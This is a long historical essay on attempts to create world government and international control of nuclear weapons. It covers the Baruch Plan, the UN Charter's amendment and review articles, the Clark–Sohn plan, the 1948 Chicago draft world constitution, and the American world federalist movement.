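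Baruch added penalties. The treaty would define offences in advance, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no state could use its veto to protect itself from punishment. Acheson thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to go to war or accept the violation, whatever the voting rule. The clause also gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

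Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days later.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What states transfer | Ownership or management of all dangerous nuclear activities | Nothing; each state keeps its own plants |
| First step | Agree on the treaty and get the system of control working | Ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months |
| Later steps | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and gives the authority its technical knowledge | States pass laws within six months to punish violations, while committees study control |
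| Punishing a state | The treaty fixes penalties, with no veto | The Security Council decides, with the veto intact |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The plan did not say who would decide when the controls were working well enough for the Americans to disarm, and in practice the Americans would have decided. The Acheson–Lilienthal report offered the reassurance that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would still be ahead. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its only nuclear advantage in return for a promise that nobody could check in a closed country.

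Negotiators often solve such problems by breaking an exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. That was difficult here because neither side could take back the most important things it would give. If the treaty collapsed after a survey of Soviet mines and factories, the Americans would still know where to aim their bombs. Once American scientists had explained how to build a bomb, the listeners would keep that knowledge. Trust became even harder during the talks, as the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 and a law that Truman signed on 1 August stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain.

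On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Nobody had a veto in the commission, though Van der Merwe and Hadshar list this as a failure caused by a Soviet veto. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto and used it in June 1948 to block a resolution approving the commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

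Perhaps no order of steps would have worked. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb project a top priority in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied details of the American design, so he could expect to have a bomb within a few years whatever happened in New York. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the controls take effect together, but it still rejected international ownership, and the talks made no progress. Still, each side could reasonably object to the order of steps in the other's plan, which allowed both to refuse without seeming to oppose control. This was the closest precedent for handing a dangerous technology to a world authority, and it failed while the United States, which held the technology, was publicly offering to hand it over.

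### Articles 108 and 109

The Charter can be changed in two ways. Under Article 108, the General Assembly adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect when two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a general conference of all UN members to review the whole Charter. Ten of the Council's fifteen members are elected, so a conference could meet even if all five permanent members opposed it. Any change the conference recommended by a two-thirds vote would need the same ratification as an Article 108 amendment.

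Article 109 was one of the concessions the great powers made to get the veto. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, acknowledging that the smaller states accepted the Charter only because it provided for a later review. In the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros says that 17 states accepted the Charter only because of Article 109, which carried an implicit promise to abolish the veto. Any such promise was unwritten, and the ratification rule let each permanent member block the veto's abolition.

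The article did not guarantee a conference either. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal would go on the agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could approve it. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the Assembly decided in November 1955 that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time," and how the Security Council agreed in December despite a Soviet vote against, which did not count as a veto. The Assembly also set up a committee to choose a date, but the committee kept recommending delay. No conference has been held in the seventy-one years since.

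### 129 of 193

Two-thirds of 193 members is 128.7, so 129 must ratify any change. Five of those must be the permanent members, and the other 188 states must supply the remaining 124. The calculation that showed the value of Philadelphia's nine-state rule also shows where the difficulty lies here. If each state independently ratifies with probability 0.9, about 169 of the 188 will do so on average, and the chance of fewer than 124 is negligible. The chance that all five permanent members ratify is

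$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

If each of the five permanent members is as likely to refuse an amendment as to ratify it, the chance that all five ratify is one in 32, or about 3%. For a 90% chance, each would have to be about 98% likely to ratify. These figures assume that the five decide independently, which may be too generous. The American states of 1787 shared a public mood that made unanimity more likely, but the permanent members include rivals, and a change that pleases the United States may alarm China or Russia for that reason. An amendment giving the UN authority over advanced AI would need the consent of both the United States and China.

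The rule does not make change impossible. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to add four seats to the Security Council and nine to the Economic and Social Council. Two permanent members, France and the Soviet Union, opposed the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965. Ryan thinks the many new members from former colonies had changed the permanent members' calculations, but he points out that enlargement did not affect the veto. Two smaller amendments followed, and the last took effect in 1973.

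Since then even uncontroversial changes have stalled. The Charter still has clauses about the "enemy states" of the Second World War, which looked obsolete in 2005, when the Assembly resolved to remove them. According to the Hindustan Times' *Japan's Leader Calls on U.N. to Drop 'Enemy State' Label*, nobody has acted on this, and China now cites the clauses against Japan. China can also block their removal.

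Members have had more success changing how they apply the Charter than amending it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. But the Council has long treated abstention and absence as concurrence, which allowed it to approve the defence of South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat two decades later, both without an amendment. Such changes can settle how the UN works or who represents a member, but it is hard to see how they could create a new authority with powers that states have never granted.

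### Clark and Sohn's limited world government

The expected review of the Charter encouraged people to plan a much larger revision. Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, began publishing proposals in 1953. The full version, *World Peace Through World Law*, appeared in 1958 and rewrote the Charter article by article.

*World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a revised Charter that would give the UN power over war and little else. All states would disarm completely, keeping only police forces for order at home. The UN would have inspectors, courts whose jurisdiction states could not refuse, its own revenue, and a standing force of several hundred thousand volunteers. The General Assembly could pass binding laws on disarmament, and an executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council.

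Clark and Sohn also proposed a solution to the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. States would begin with a census of all their weapons and then cut their forces by a tenth each year for ten years, with inspectors checking each cut. Because all states would disarm at the same pace, none would get far ahead of the others or fall far behind. This works better for armies, which can be cut by tenths, than for knowledge of how to build a weapon.

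An assembly that passes binding laws cannot easily give every state one vote, because states with a small fraction of the world's people could then outvote the rest. Seats in proportion to population would have given China and India together more than a third of the total. Clark and Sohn compromised with a scale that gave China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States 30 representatives each, and other states fewer, in steps down to one for the smallest. At the time, that would have meant one representative for about 22 million Chinese, one for about 6 million Americans and one for the 170,000 people of Iceland. An Icelander's share of a representative would have been more than a hundred times a Chinese citizen's, but representation would still have been far less unequal than in the General Assembly, where China and Iceland each have one vote.

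The scale settles how much say each nation should have, but the ratification rule brought back the veto. Clark and Sohn wanted approval by five-sixths of the world's nations, including every one of the largest. This gave more states a veto over the new government's creation than now hold one in the Security Council, although no state could veto its daily work. Clark and Sohn probably had no choice, since a disarmament plan that left out a great power would have been pointless. No government adopted the plan as its policy.

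### The campaign for a review conference

Interest in Article 109 revived around the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, at first among academics. In November 2024 the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference. Activists and former UN officials then formed the Article 109 Coalition. Its advocacy director, Sofía García, dates its founding to May 2025 in an interview with the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, *O apelo para a renovação da ONU não pode ser travado*. The coalition launched publicly in New York that September. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, has pledged A$1.7 million.

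Politicians have since given more support to a Charter review conference under Article 109. The Club de Madrid, a forum of over 100 former heads of state and government, recommended one in June 2026, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). In September Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that members should review the Charter, though her specific demand was to delete the enemy-state clauses. At the same session the leaders of several countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Canada, launched Partners for Multilateralism, a group that supports UN reform, according to The Brussels Times' *Global summit with EU unveils new alliance for reforming UN* (2026). None of these steps was a vote to call a conference.

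Supporters have to explain what a conference could achieve when any permanent member can refuse to ratify the result. Ryan, the most candid of them, concedes that no procedure removes this obstacle. He still recommends a conference because it would put the five permanent members under public pressure and let the more than 140 members that did not found the UN take part in reviewing its rules. Governments could also agree on interpretations of the existing text. They could insist, for example, on the neglected rule from Yalta that a party to a dispute must abstain from some votes. The argument about interpretation is weaker than the others, because the General Assembly can already adopt declarations without a conference. In 2022, for example, it decided to hold a debate each time a permanent member uses the veto.

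Other supporters focus on the negotiations. Bellion-Jourdan (2026) argues in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that better-designed talks could open the way to a conference despite current tensions. That may be right, and a good process might also produce a text that the five permanent members dislike less, but they would know from the start that they could reject it.

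Some governments fear that a conference would weaken the Charter's commitments on human rights and gender equality. In *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), an interview CIVICUS published in November, the coalition's director, Heba Aly, replies that attempts to weaken such norms in the General Assembly have failed to win two-thirds support. The ratification rule offers more protection, since it blocks bad amendments as effectively as good ones. However, it does not apply to declarations, and Ryan suggests that the resolution calling the conference should limit its scope and reaffirm the Charter's purposes at the start. This would be another constraint set before the conference begins, this time by the Assembly's majority.

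In a more modest effort, France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the permanent members voluntarily withhold their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. Britain joined the non-binding pledge in September 2026, bringing the number of supporting states to 128, one short of two-thirds of the membership, according to Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes*.

The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly votes for a conference in 2027, and preparations and public consultations run from 2028 to 2030.

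## The Chicago draft of a world constitution, 1945 to 1951

While governments argued over the Baruch Plan, a group of professors in Chicago, the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, tried to found a world government by writing its constitution first and hoping that somebody would adopt it. No government had asked for the draft, so nobody could give the committee instructions or reject its text, but nobody had to act on it either.

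### A committee formed after Hiroshima

Physicists had built the first artificial nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942, and some of its professors thought the university should now lead the work on how to govern the results. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the university's head, Robert Hutchins, argued on the radio for world institutions stronger than those of the UN Charter, according to an article by René Wadlow for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. On 16 September two of his professors, the Italian-born writer Giuseppe Antonio Borgese and the philosopher Richard McKeon, wrote to him with a plan. *Philosophy in Action* (Bravo 2009), an undergraduate thesis that draws on the committee's archive, reprints their letter in full.

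Borgese and McKeon considered and rejected each of the policies then being proposed. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, since no expert expected its monopoly to last more than five years. Sharing the secret at once would be reckless while nobody could control how others used it. International inspectors might search the Soviet Union for hidden plants, but the American plants would keep running, and the Russians would see the arrangement as foreign rule. They might refuse, or agree and build in secret. Nine months later the Soviet Union raised much the same objection to Baruch's plan.

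The two men concluded that only a world state could contain both powers, and that diplomats would never design one because their job was to defend national sovereignty. They took the American framers of 1787 as their model. They asked for no more than $200,000, ten to fifteen members and a strict one-year limit, and Hutchins agreed to fund the work.

Thirteen men did most of the work on the draft. Hutchins was president, McKeon chairman and Borgese secretary. Four more came from Chicago: the philosopher Mortimer Adler, the law dean Wilber Katz, the anthropologist Robert Redfield and Rexford Tugwell, a former governor of Puerto Rico who had served in Roosevelt's administration. The others were Stringfellow Barr, Albert Guérard, Erich Kahler, James Landis, Charles McIlwain and Harold Innis. All but Innis, who taught in Toronto, worked in the United States. The founding letter had suggested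 recruiting people from other countries and continents, but the committee, whose draft divided the world into regions, had no member from Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Soviet Union.

### How one draft beat four others

The committee met thirteen times between November 1945 and July 1947, in New York or Chicago. In December 1945 Adler and McKeon presented a report that sorted possible world orders into alliances, leagues, federal unions and unitary states. In a federal union, local governments get their authority from their own people, while in a unitary state the centre creates them and can abolish them. Landis presented a study of the minimum authority a central government would need.

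The next day Borgese produced a complete constitution of 41 articles, which he had written alone. The committee had planned to settle general principles first. Its members quarreled over whether to discuss his text at all, and had to adjourn. By May 1946 Adler, Guérard, McKeon and Tugwell had also written drafts or sketches. Borgese and Adler merged their versions in January 1947, and from then on the committee discussed only the merged text, over McKeon's objections. It approved the second revision in July 1947.

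Bravo traces the final version back to the draft that Borgese brought to the December meeting, when his colleagues had only a list of questions. Borgese had no power over them, but having a finished document gave him an advantage similar to the one the great powers had at San Francisco.

### Why McKeon refused to sign

McKeon had wanted a narrower and more flexible constitution. The first task of his world government would be to keep the peace, and it would have its own taxes and courts and command all atomic weapons. It would gain further powers as its members learned to work together. Nations could merge or divide themselves into suitable units, and voters everywhere would directly elect the legislature. The executive would be a committee under a prime minister whom the legislature could dismiss. McKeon opposed making nations surrender all their arms immediately, because he thought no national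 leader could prudently agree to it.

In August 1947 Borgese asked McKeon to sign the finished text. McKeon replied that he would gladly have signed it as a compromise, the best the committee was likely to agree on. But Borgese had written that a signature meant approval of the principles and the main institutions, and McKeon approved of neither. He thought the text too close to a single ideology to win over people with other philosophies, and gave its appeal to natural law as an example. He saw a drift towards a unitary state and called the strong executive "a monument to FDR". He also thought it unjust to list the world's regions in advance instead of letting the nations concerned decide for themselves.

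McKeon still offered to sign a statement saying that the members disagreed but hoped to focus discussion. Borgese answered in September that such a signature would spoil all the others, and that the committee would go on without McKeon. Eleven members signed and two, McKeon and Landis, did not, though Borgese described the result as unanimity minus one.

Bravo's supervisor had studied under McKeon, and Bravo clearly takes McKeon's side, but the letters themselves show that McKeon and Borgese disagreed about what the document was for. McKeon wrote as if real governments would one day have to accept it. Borgese told him that relations at the United Nations had become so bad that a radical proposal was now more realistic than a compromise. Borgese could respond to worsening relations with a more radical proposal because no government had to ratify the draft.

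### The powers of the world republic

*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) listed nineteen powers for a Federal Republic of the World. The republic could make laws that bound individuals as well as states, raise taxes, issue money, regulate commerce, run transport and communications where it had an interest in them, and approve or reject national laws on migration. It could also settle disputes between states, decide on new borders and intervene in violence inside a state that threatened world peace or justice. The draft called the republic "indivisible and one", which seems to bar members from leaving. As in the United States Constitution, the member states kept all powers that the text neither gave to the federal government nor denied to them.

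The Chicago committee considered and rejected a world government limited almost entirely to preventing war, which Clark and Sohn would later propose. Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (1946) gave their reasons in a November 1946 radio discussion, *The Making of World Government*. Tugwell thought it would be easier to get what people wanted most than to get the minimum. Borgese pointed out that Americans were the only people who feared just the atomic bomb, since every other country was already exposed to ordinary weapons. He argued that a government that only prevented atomic war would protect Americans and give the poor nothing in return, and he called it a state with police but no justice.

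Borgese makes a good point about what the poor would get, and it helps explain why the committee promised aid to states that could not afford schools or social security. Tugwell's argument is weaker because, although voters might well prefer a government that did more for them, any national government that had to ratify the text would also give up more.

### Delegates, regions and the largest populations

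The people of each country would directly elect delegates to a Federal Convention, one for each million inhabitants and another for a remainder above half a million. Countries with between 100,000 and a million people would get one delegate, and smaller ones would vote with a neighbour. Delegates would vote as individuals. They would meet for thirty days every three years, mainly to elect other officials.

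The committee also divided the world into nine regions and gave most of them invented names, such as Atlantis for the United States and its associates. Britain could choose between Atlantis and Europa, and Pakistan could join the Middle East, India or South-East Asia. The delegates of each region would nominate 27 of its people for the World Council, the main lawmaking body, and the whole Convention would choose nine from each list. World organisations would nominate eighteen more members from anywhere, bringing the Council to 99.

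The table gives approximate numbers of delegates for six regions whose core membership is easy to identify, based on rounded populations for about 1950, close to the draft's date, and for today.

| Region | Delegates, about 1950 | Delegates today | Council seats reserved for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Korea and Japan | 650 | 1,650 | 9 |
| India | 360 | 1,450 | 9 |
| Africa south of the Sahara | 180 | 1,250 | 9 |
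| Russia (the Soviet Union in 1950) | 180 | 145 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 170 | 660 | 9 |
| United States | 150 | 345 | 9 |
| Whole world | 2,500 | 8,200 | 81, plus 18 from anywhere |

Today the delegates from East Asia, India and Africa south of the Sahara would make up about 53% of the Convention, but only 27 of the Council's 99 seats would be reserved for those regions. Each reserved Indian seat would represent about 160 million people, and each Russian seat about 16 million. The large regions would keep some influence over other regions' seats because all delegates vote on all the lists, but they could choose only among candidates nominated by each region's own delegates.

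The imbalance was deliberate. Bravo found in the transcripts that Borgese feared the numbers of other peoples would crush Anglo-American influence if seats followed population. McKeon called the result "fanciful mathematics". Some departure from population was probably unavoidable, since Clark and Sohn needed one too and no great power was likely to accept being permanently outvoted. But nine equal regions also overrepresent people in the less populous ones, and a dozen Americans and a Canadian had drawn up the list of who belonged to each region.

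The Convention's size would also be a problem. With eight hours of debate a day for thirty days, 2,500 delegates would have less than six minutes each to speak, and 8,200 would have less than two. That may be enough to vote, but delegates could hardly get to know the people they were electing.

### President, Council and courts

Each regional group could nominate up to three candidates for President, from any region. The Convention would choose three of them, then elect one by a two-thirds majority. The delegates from India and East Asia would have more than a third of the votes both in 1950 and today, so together they could block a candidate. But after three failed ballots, the last-placed candidate would drop out, and a simple majority would decide between the other two. The President would serve one six-year term, and the next President would have to come from a different region.

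The Council could pass laws, and the President could veto them. Overriding a veto required two-thirds of the Council's members and a majority of the Grand Tribunal, a court of sixty judges. But the President appointed these judges and presided over the court as Chief Justice. He also chaired the seven-member Supreme Court, which reviewed the Tribunal's decisions, and he could pardon offenders.

Judges would serve fifteen years, with twelve replaced every three years, so after the first presidency each President would normally appoint 24 of the sixty. Impeaching him would require three-quarters of the Council and three-quarters of the Tribunal, so sixteen judges, fewer than he would have appointed, could block it. The committee saw part of this danger and let the Council override the first President, who would appoint the whole court, without the judges' support. These rules give some support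 to McKeon's fear that an independent executive would end in deadlock with the legislature or in tyranny over it.

The Council could remove ministers only by passing two votes of no confidence at least three months apart, each with fifty or more members in favour. This would force out the cabinet and the Chancellor, who would run the government for the President. Existing states would have much less influence, because their representatives would sit in a House of Nationalities and States that could advise and prepare business but not vote on laws. A Planning Agency of 21 members would draw up budgets and judge whether development projects were socially useful.

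The committee's most unusual office was the Tribune of the People, a spokesman for minorities. After electing the Council, the Convention would vote on candidates for Tribune and appoint the one who came second. The Tribune could not come from the President's region. He would defend individuals and groups against the world government or their own states, argue cases before the Grand Tribunal, and force the Supreme Court to review a ruling. Choosing the runner-up is a clever way to give a losing side an officer with real legal powers, but it works less well if the majority splits its votes between two friendly candidates, which the secret ballot would make hard to detect.

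### Armed force and emergencies

Countries would give up their armies and keep only militias for order at home. A Chamber of Guardians would have sole control of the world's armed forces. Its voting members would be the President and six Council members elected jointly by the Council and the Grand Tribunal. Serving officers could not join, and at most two Guardians could come from the same region.

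The Guardians would also limit the size and technology of national militias, and only the world government could make weapons above those limits. Current proposals for authority over advanced AI rely on a similar threshold. An Institute of Technology would advise the Guardians on the militia limits, but the Guardians' technical and strategic decisions would be final and could be kept secret, so a state that thought a limit unfair would have trouble learning the reasons for it.

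In an emergency, the Council and the Tribunal, each by a two-thirds vote, could suspend free speech, assembly and travel for six months at a time, and could give the President extraordinary powers. Only the Guardians could propose either step. They could also spend extra money before seeking approval, but risked impeachment if the Council refused.

The rule for removing Guardians is hard to defend. If most of the Guardians expected sedition in a member's home region, that member would lose his seat unless all the others voted to keep him. A majority could have used this to remove a colleague who disagreed with them, and it would have done the most damage when a region had a serious grievance and most needed a representative.

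### Rights, property and colonies

The committee put duties before rights, beginning with the duty to advance humanity through work. It declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race. Private owners could keep their shares, but the common good would limit how they used them. The world government would buy out any business that had become a transnational monopoly. Courts could strike down any law, national or federal, that discriminated by race, nation, sex, caste, creed or doctrine, which in 1948 would have ended racial segregation in the American South.

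Adler recognised that dictatorships would reject such a text for its free elections, and that economic conservatives, above all in the United States, would reject it for its treatment of property. The founding letter had called for an order that could contain both the American and the Soviet systems, but the published version gave each government a strong reason to refuse it.

The rights also had a gap, because the committee distinguished citizens from people who were still a "ward and pupil of the World Commonwealth" and let the world government administer territories that this government judged unready to govern themselves. Much of Africa and parts of Asia were still colonies. Their people would have elected delegates like everyone else, but a distant government would have decided when they were ready for self-government.

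### Amending and ratifying the constitution

Amendments would need two-thirds of the Council, two-thirds of the Grand Tribunal and then two-thirds of the Federal Convention. Unlike the UN Charter, the draft let no state block an amendment. The Convention could consider amendments only at its third meeting and every nine years after that. If it first met in year zero, the first amendments could come in year six. The committee barred that session from changing the regions, so they would have been fixed until year fifteen.

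Articles 1 to 44, which set up the government and its amending power, do not specify how many states or voters must ratify the constitution. Article 4 refers to Articles 46 and 47 for exceptional votes in which delegates would not act as individuals. The committee members had different ideas about how the republic would begin. In the preamble, governments decide to join and surrender their arms, although sovereignty then belongs to the people of the world. McKeon expected a "Founding Convention" to start from the committee's version and approve a final text. Tugwell told radio listeners that a world government had to come from a constitutional convention of the world's people, and he doubted that the United Nations could serve as one. Yet Bravo reports that the published draft called on the United Nations to carry it out.

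None of these bodies had agreed to act. The professors faced no upstream constraints, because they had convened themselves, and no downstream constraints, because no ratifier was waiting for their text. This is clearest in how the text treats the Soviet Union and the United States. At San Francisco both countries could insist on a veto. The Chicago committee could abolish the veto and national armies in a few sentences because no one in the room represented a military power that could walk out.

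Borgese admitted in 1946 that there was "not much immediate chance" of adoption. He hoped the draft would still influence events, as he thought the Atlantic Charter had despite being weak and contradictory. But Roosevelt and Churchill, who issued the Charter in 1941 as a statement of war aims, commanded two of the largest armed forces in the world, while the Chicago committee had only a university and a journal.

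### Reception, and the second draft that never came

The committee published its draft in March 1948 in *Common Cause*, the monthly journal it had started the year before. The *Saturday Review of Literature* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it. *Time* introduced it with a story about the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had once opposed American involvement in foreign wars. Lindbergh had telephoned Hutchins two years earlier to ask what world government was, saying he might be for it, and Hutchins had told him to call back in about two years.

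Bravo reports that more than a million copies of the draft eventually circulated, in forty languages. He also reports that the American and Soviet press criticized it fiercely, that it had little direct political influence, and that the United Nations never seriously considered it. The draft evidently interested readers, but they had no vote on it, and no government took it up.

In 1946 the committee planned to call an advisory council of about fifty people to criticise the text once it was ready, and Borgese told McKeon that there would be plenty of chances for corrections until the world state was born. Wadlow says there was no second draft but gives no reason. Bravo describes the version in Borgese's 1953 book as revised in a footnote, so Borgese may have changed some details himself.

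Lack of money is one likely reason the committee never produced a second draft. The University of Chicago Press stopped funding *Common Cause* after June 1951, as Hutchins was leaving for the Ford Foundation. By then the Cold War had also reduced popular support for world government. The committee probably also had little reason to revise, because a second draft usually answers objections from people whose agreement the drafters need, and it had no such people to bargain with. *A Constitution for the World* (Mann Borgese, Hooker and colleagues, 1965) reissued the text with essays on its main institutions but kept the 1947–48 wording. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, Giuseppe's widow, later turned to the law of the oceans, where governments were actually negotiating.

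### Can world law come before a world community?

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr joined the committee but withdrew early. His essay "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, became one of the best-known attacks on the idea.

1. A thing can be necessary without being possible, so the danger of atomic war does not show that anyone can create a world government.
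2. Governments do not begin when people sign a contract. A people that already trusts one another to some degree gives itself a government, and the constitution makes an existing union closer.
3. Most people obey the law because their community accepts it as roughly just, and the police deal with a minority. If a large part of the population rejects the government's authority, force leads to civil war or tyranny.
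4. Governments can strengthen a community but have little power to create one.
5. The world has only weak ties of this kind, such as trade, a sense of common humanity and the fear of destruction. Nations have often united against a common enemy, but fear of one another has not made them one people.

If this is right, a world constitution would either go unused or need so much force that it would become a tyranny. Niebuhr also had a religious reason for distrust, though the political argument doesn't depend on it. Bravo summarises the religious reason as the view that governments reproduce the faults of human nature, and that a world power would intrude on the authority of God.

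Committee members had already given several replies before the essay appeared. Borgese's was "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible", the inference that Niebuhr rejected. This is wrong as stated, since people have often needed things they could not get. A more careful version would be that people try harder when they understand that they must, but the great powers' behaviour after 1945 did not match that prediction.

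Borgese also claimed that a world community was already forming. He said that even the Russians called themselves democrats, and that a common political language suggests some common belief. Bravo's account includes a counterexample. In September 1945 the Soviet diplomat Ivan Maisky told the Western allies that his government used "democracy" to mean social democracy while they used it to mean political democracy, and that the confusion was causing friction. The shared word had hidden a disagreement about whether Poland should have free elections.

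The American example, which the founding letter relied on, supports Niebuhr's argument more than the committee's. Borgese and McKeon called the United States "a child of the mind", a country that thinkers had deliberately designed. But the thirteen states had already fought a war together and had a common congress, and most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. Even so, two states stayed outside the new union at first. The framers strengthened an existing union, which is what Niebuhr said constitutions do.

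McKeon gave the best reply, in a lecture at Princeton in October 1946. He argued that political institutions should come before a moral community, because people can agree on limited actions without agreeing on theories or creeds. They could accept the same rule on atomic weapons for different reasons and then learn to trust one another by applying it. Niebuhr's argument is weakest where he treats a government as a single thing that a community can or cannot support, because some powers need much less shared belief than others. Countries with opposed ideologies may obey the same limit on a weapon out of self-interest, as long as each can see the others doing so.

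This reply supports McKeon's narrower constitution, which the committee had set aside, but not the draft that the committee published. A government that can approve migration laws, buy out monopolies and strike down discriminatory laws has to make decisions that many people will think unjust, so it needs the wide acceptance that Niebuhr thought was missing. The committee seems to have expected resistance, since it wrote a rule for regions in revolt.

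Niebuhr's argument about enforcement is also strong. Agreement on a limited rule may last while everyone benefits, but a government that wants to break the rule will ask why it should obey a world body at all. McKeon would have given his federation an army and all the atomic weapons, so it could have used force against such a government. But his plan did not explain why the United States would hand over its bombs before cooperation had produced the expected trust. The Baruch negotiations were already failing over that question when he spoke at Princeton.

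## The world federalist movement and the conventions it called, 1937 to 1991

Niebuhr's essay of April 1949 attacked a popular movement as well as the Chicago professors. By then tens of thousands of Americans were paying dues to an organisation that wanted a world government, and over a hundred members of Congress supported a resolution in favour of one. World federalists mostly agreed on the goal but disagreed about who was entitled to call the founding convention, and they were still arguing about it long after most of their supporters had left.

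### From one pamphlet to a mass movement

In their 1937 pamphlet *Chaos, War or a New World Order?*, Rosika Schwimmer and Lola Maverick Lloyd proposed a world constitutional convention to found a federation open to every nation, with directly elected representatives and no armies. Their more unusual proposals included a single world system of dates and an economy that mixed global free trade with central command. Their campaign stayed small, but it reached legislators. In 1938 a convention revising New York's state constitution urged President Roosevelt to call a world convention, and sympathetic congressmen introduced peace bills in 1940 and 1941, none of which became law.

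The war brought larger audiences. Clarence Streit, an American journalist, proposed a union of fifteen democracies in *Union Now* (1939). Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that contact between sovereign nations causes wars, and that wars would continue until those nations came under a common law. The book appeared in thirty languages. Reves thought the United Nations was a step in the wrong direction because its Charter rested on national sovereignty. Albert Einstein endorsed the book, appealed to the General Assembly in October 1947 for a world government, and later helped federalists raise money.

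In February 1947 five American groups met in Asheville, North Carolina, and merged into the United World Federalists. The new organization wanted a world government with only enough power to prevent war. Its first president was Cord Meyer, a former Marine who had lost an eye on Guam and had worked for an American delegate at the San Francisco conference.

### Three ways to call a convention

In August 1947 more than fifty federalist organisations met at Montreux, in Switzerland, and declared that the real choice was between federalism and power politics, not between capitalism and communism. They wanted a world federation open to all nations, with laws that bound individuals directly. They asked federalists both to press governments to turn the United Nations into a federation and to prepare an unofficial world constituent assembly, to meet by 1950.

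| | Amend the UN Charter | Parliaments call a convention | Peoples elect delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | The UN's members, under the Charter's own rules | National legislatures | Private committees |
| Delegates | Government representatives | People whom parliaments appoint or voters elect | People whom voters elect, officially or not |
| Ratifier | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | The parliaments, or voters in a referendum | Voters or special conventions in each country |
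| Main supporters | United World Federalists | Sympathetic members of parliament, especially in Britain | Fyke Farmer, the Crusade for World Government and later the Iselys |

Amending the UN Charter was the clearest legal path, but any permanent member could block it. The parliamentary route avoided the Soviet veto, but a government with a majority in its own parliament could usually stop a bill it disliked. Popular elections needed nobody's permission, at least in free countries. Their supporters made the serious argument that governments would never abolish their own sovereignty, so asking them first was a waste of time.

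The federalists also argued over whether the Soviet Union had to be a member. Streit's supporters thought that only like-minded democracies could federate soon. The United World Federalists at first explicitly rejected this view. Chester Bowles, a prominent Democrat, argued that the purpose of a world government was not to bring Russia and America together but "to keep them apart." Alan Cranston, the organisation's president in 1950 and later a senator, similarly argued that people create governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully. This is a decent answer to Niebuhr, though it doesn't explain why rivals who need a government would agree to one.

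### How much support there was

Federalists liked to quote large numbers, and several of those numbers need checking.

Yoder's *The United World Federalists* is the best independent history, though Yoder is a critic who thinks the movement betrayed itself. It puts membership at about 18,000 at the merger and 45,000 in 1949, in 720 chapters. Draper's *World Government* (1949), a hostile article in a socialist newspaper, reported that the organisation claimed 30,000 or 40,000 members that June. A chapter leader later remembered a peak of 60,000, which looks too high. Annual dues were three dollars, so the roughly 40,000 members in 1951 would have paid about $120,000 of that year's total income of a little over $180,000. Yoder's membership figures are therefore at least plausible.

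The number of state legislatures that passed resolutions asking Washington to support a world federation is less certain. Yoder counts 16 by 1948, mostly thanks to Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer who lobbied them almost alone. Flax, who ran the successor organisation, gives 23 without dates in *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022). The two totals are compatible only if seven more states acted after 1948 or Flax counted more loosely.

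In 1949 six state legislatures went further and applied to Congress for a national convention to amend the United States Constitution so that the country could join a world federal government. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* lists California, Connecticut, Florida, Maine, New Jersey and North Carolina, relying on unnamed websites, but the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) confirms Connecticut's application in its own records. Congress must call such a convention when two-thirds of the states apply. With 48 states at the time, the federalists needed 32 applications and were 26 short.

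In November 1948, Connecticut voters approved the federalists' position by 130,548 votes to 11,467, or about 92%. Massachusetts voters had supported it nine to one in an earlier referendum. But roughly 880,000 people in Connecticut voted for president the same day, so only about one in six of them answered the question on world government. Either most voters skipped it or only some towns asked it. The result was also not binding.

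Opinion polls have a similar weakness. In 1946 Gallup found that 52% of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force, while 24% were opposed. Two years later Meyer cited a Roper poll in which 63% wanted the United States to take the lead in strengthening the United Nations into a federation. The federalists also reported that 53 of the 65 candidates for Congress who answered a 1946 questionnaire favoured a world federation with majority rule. But hundreds of candidates stood that year, and those who liked the idea had more reason to reply.

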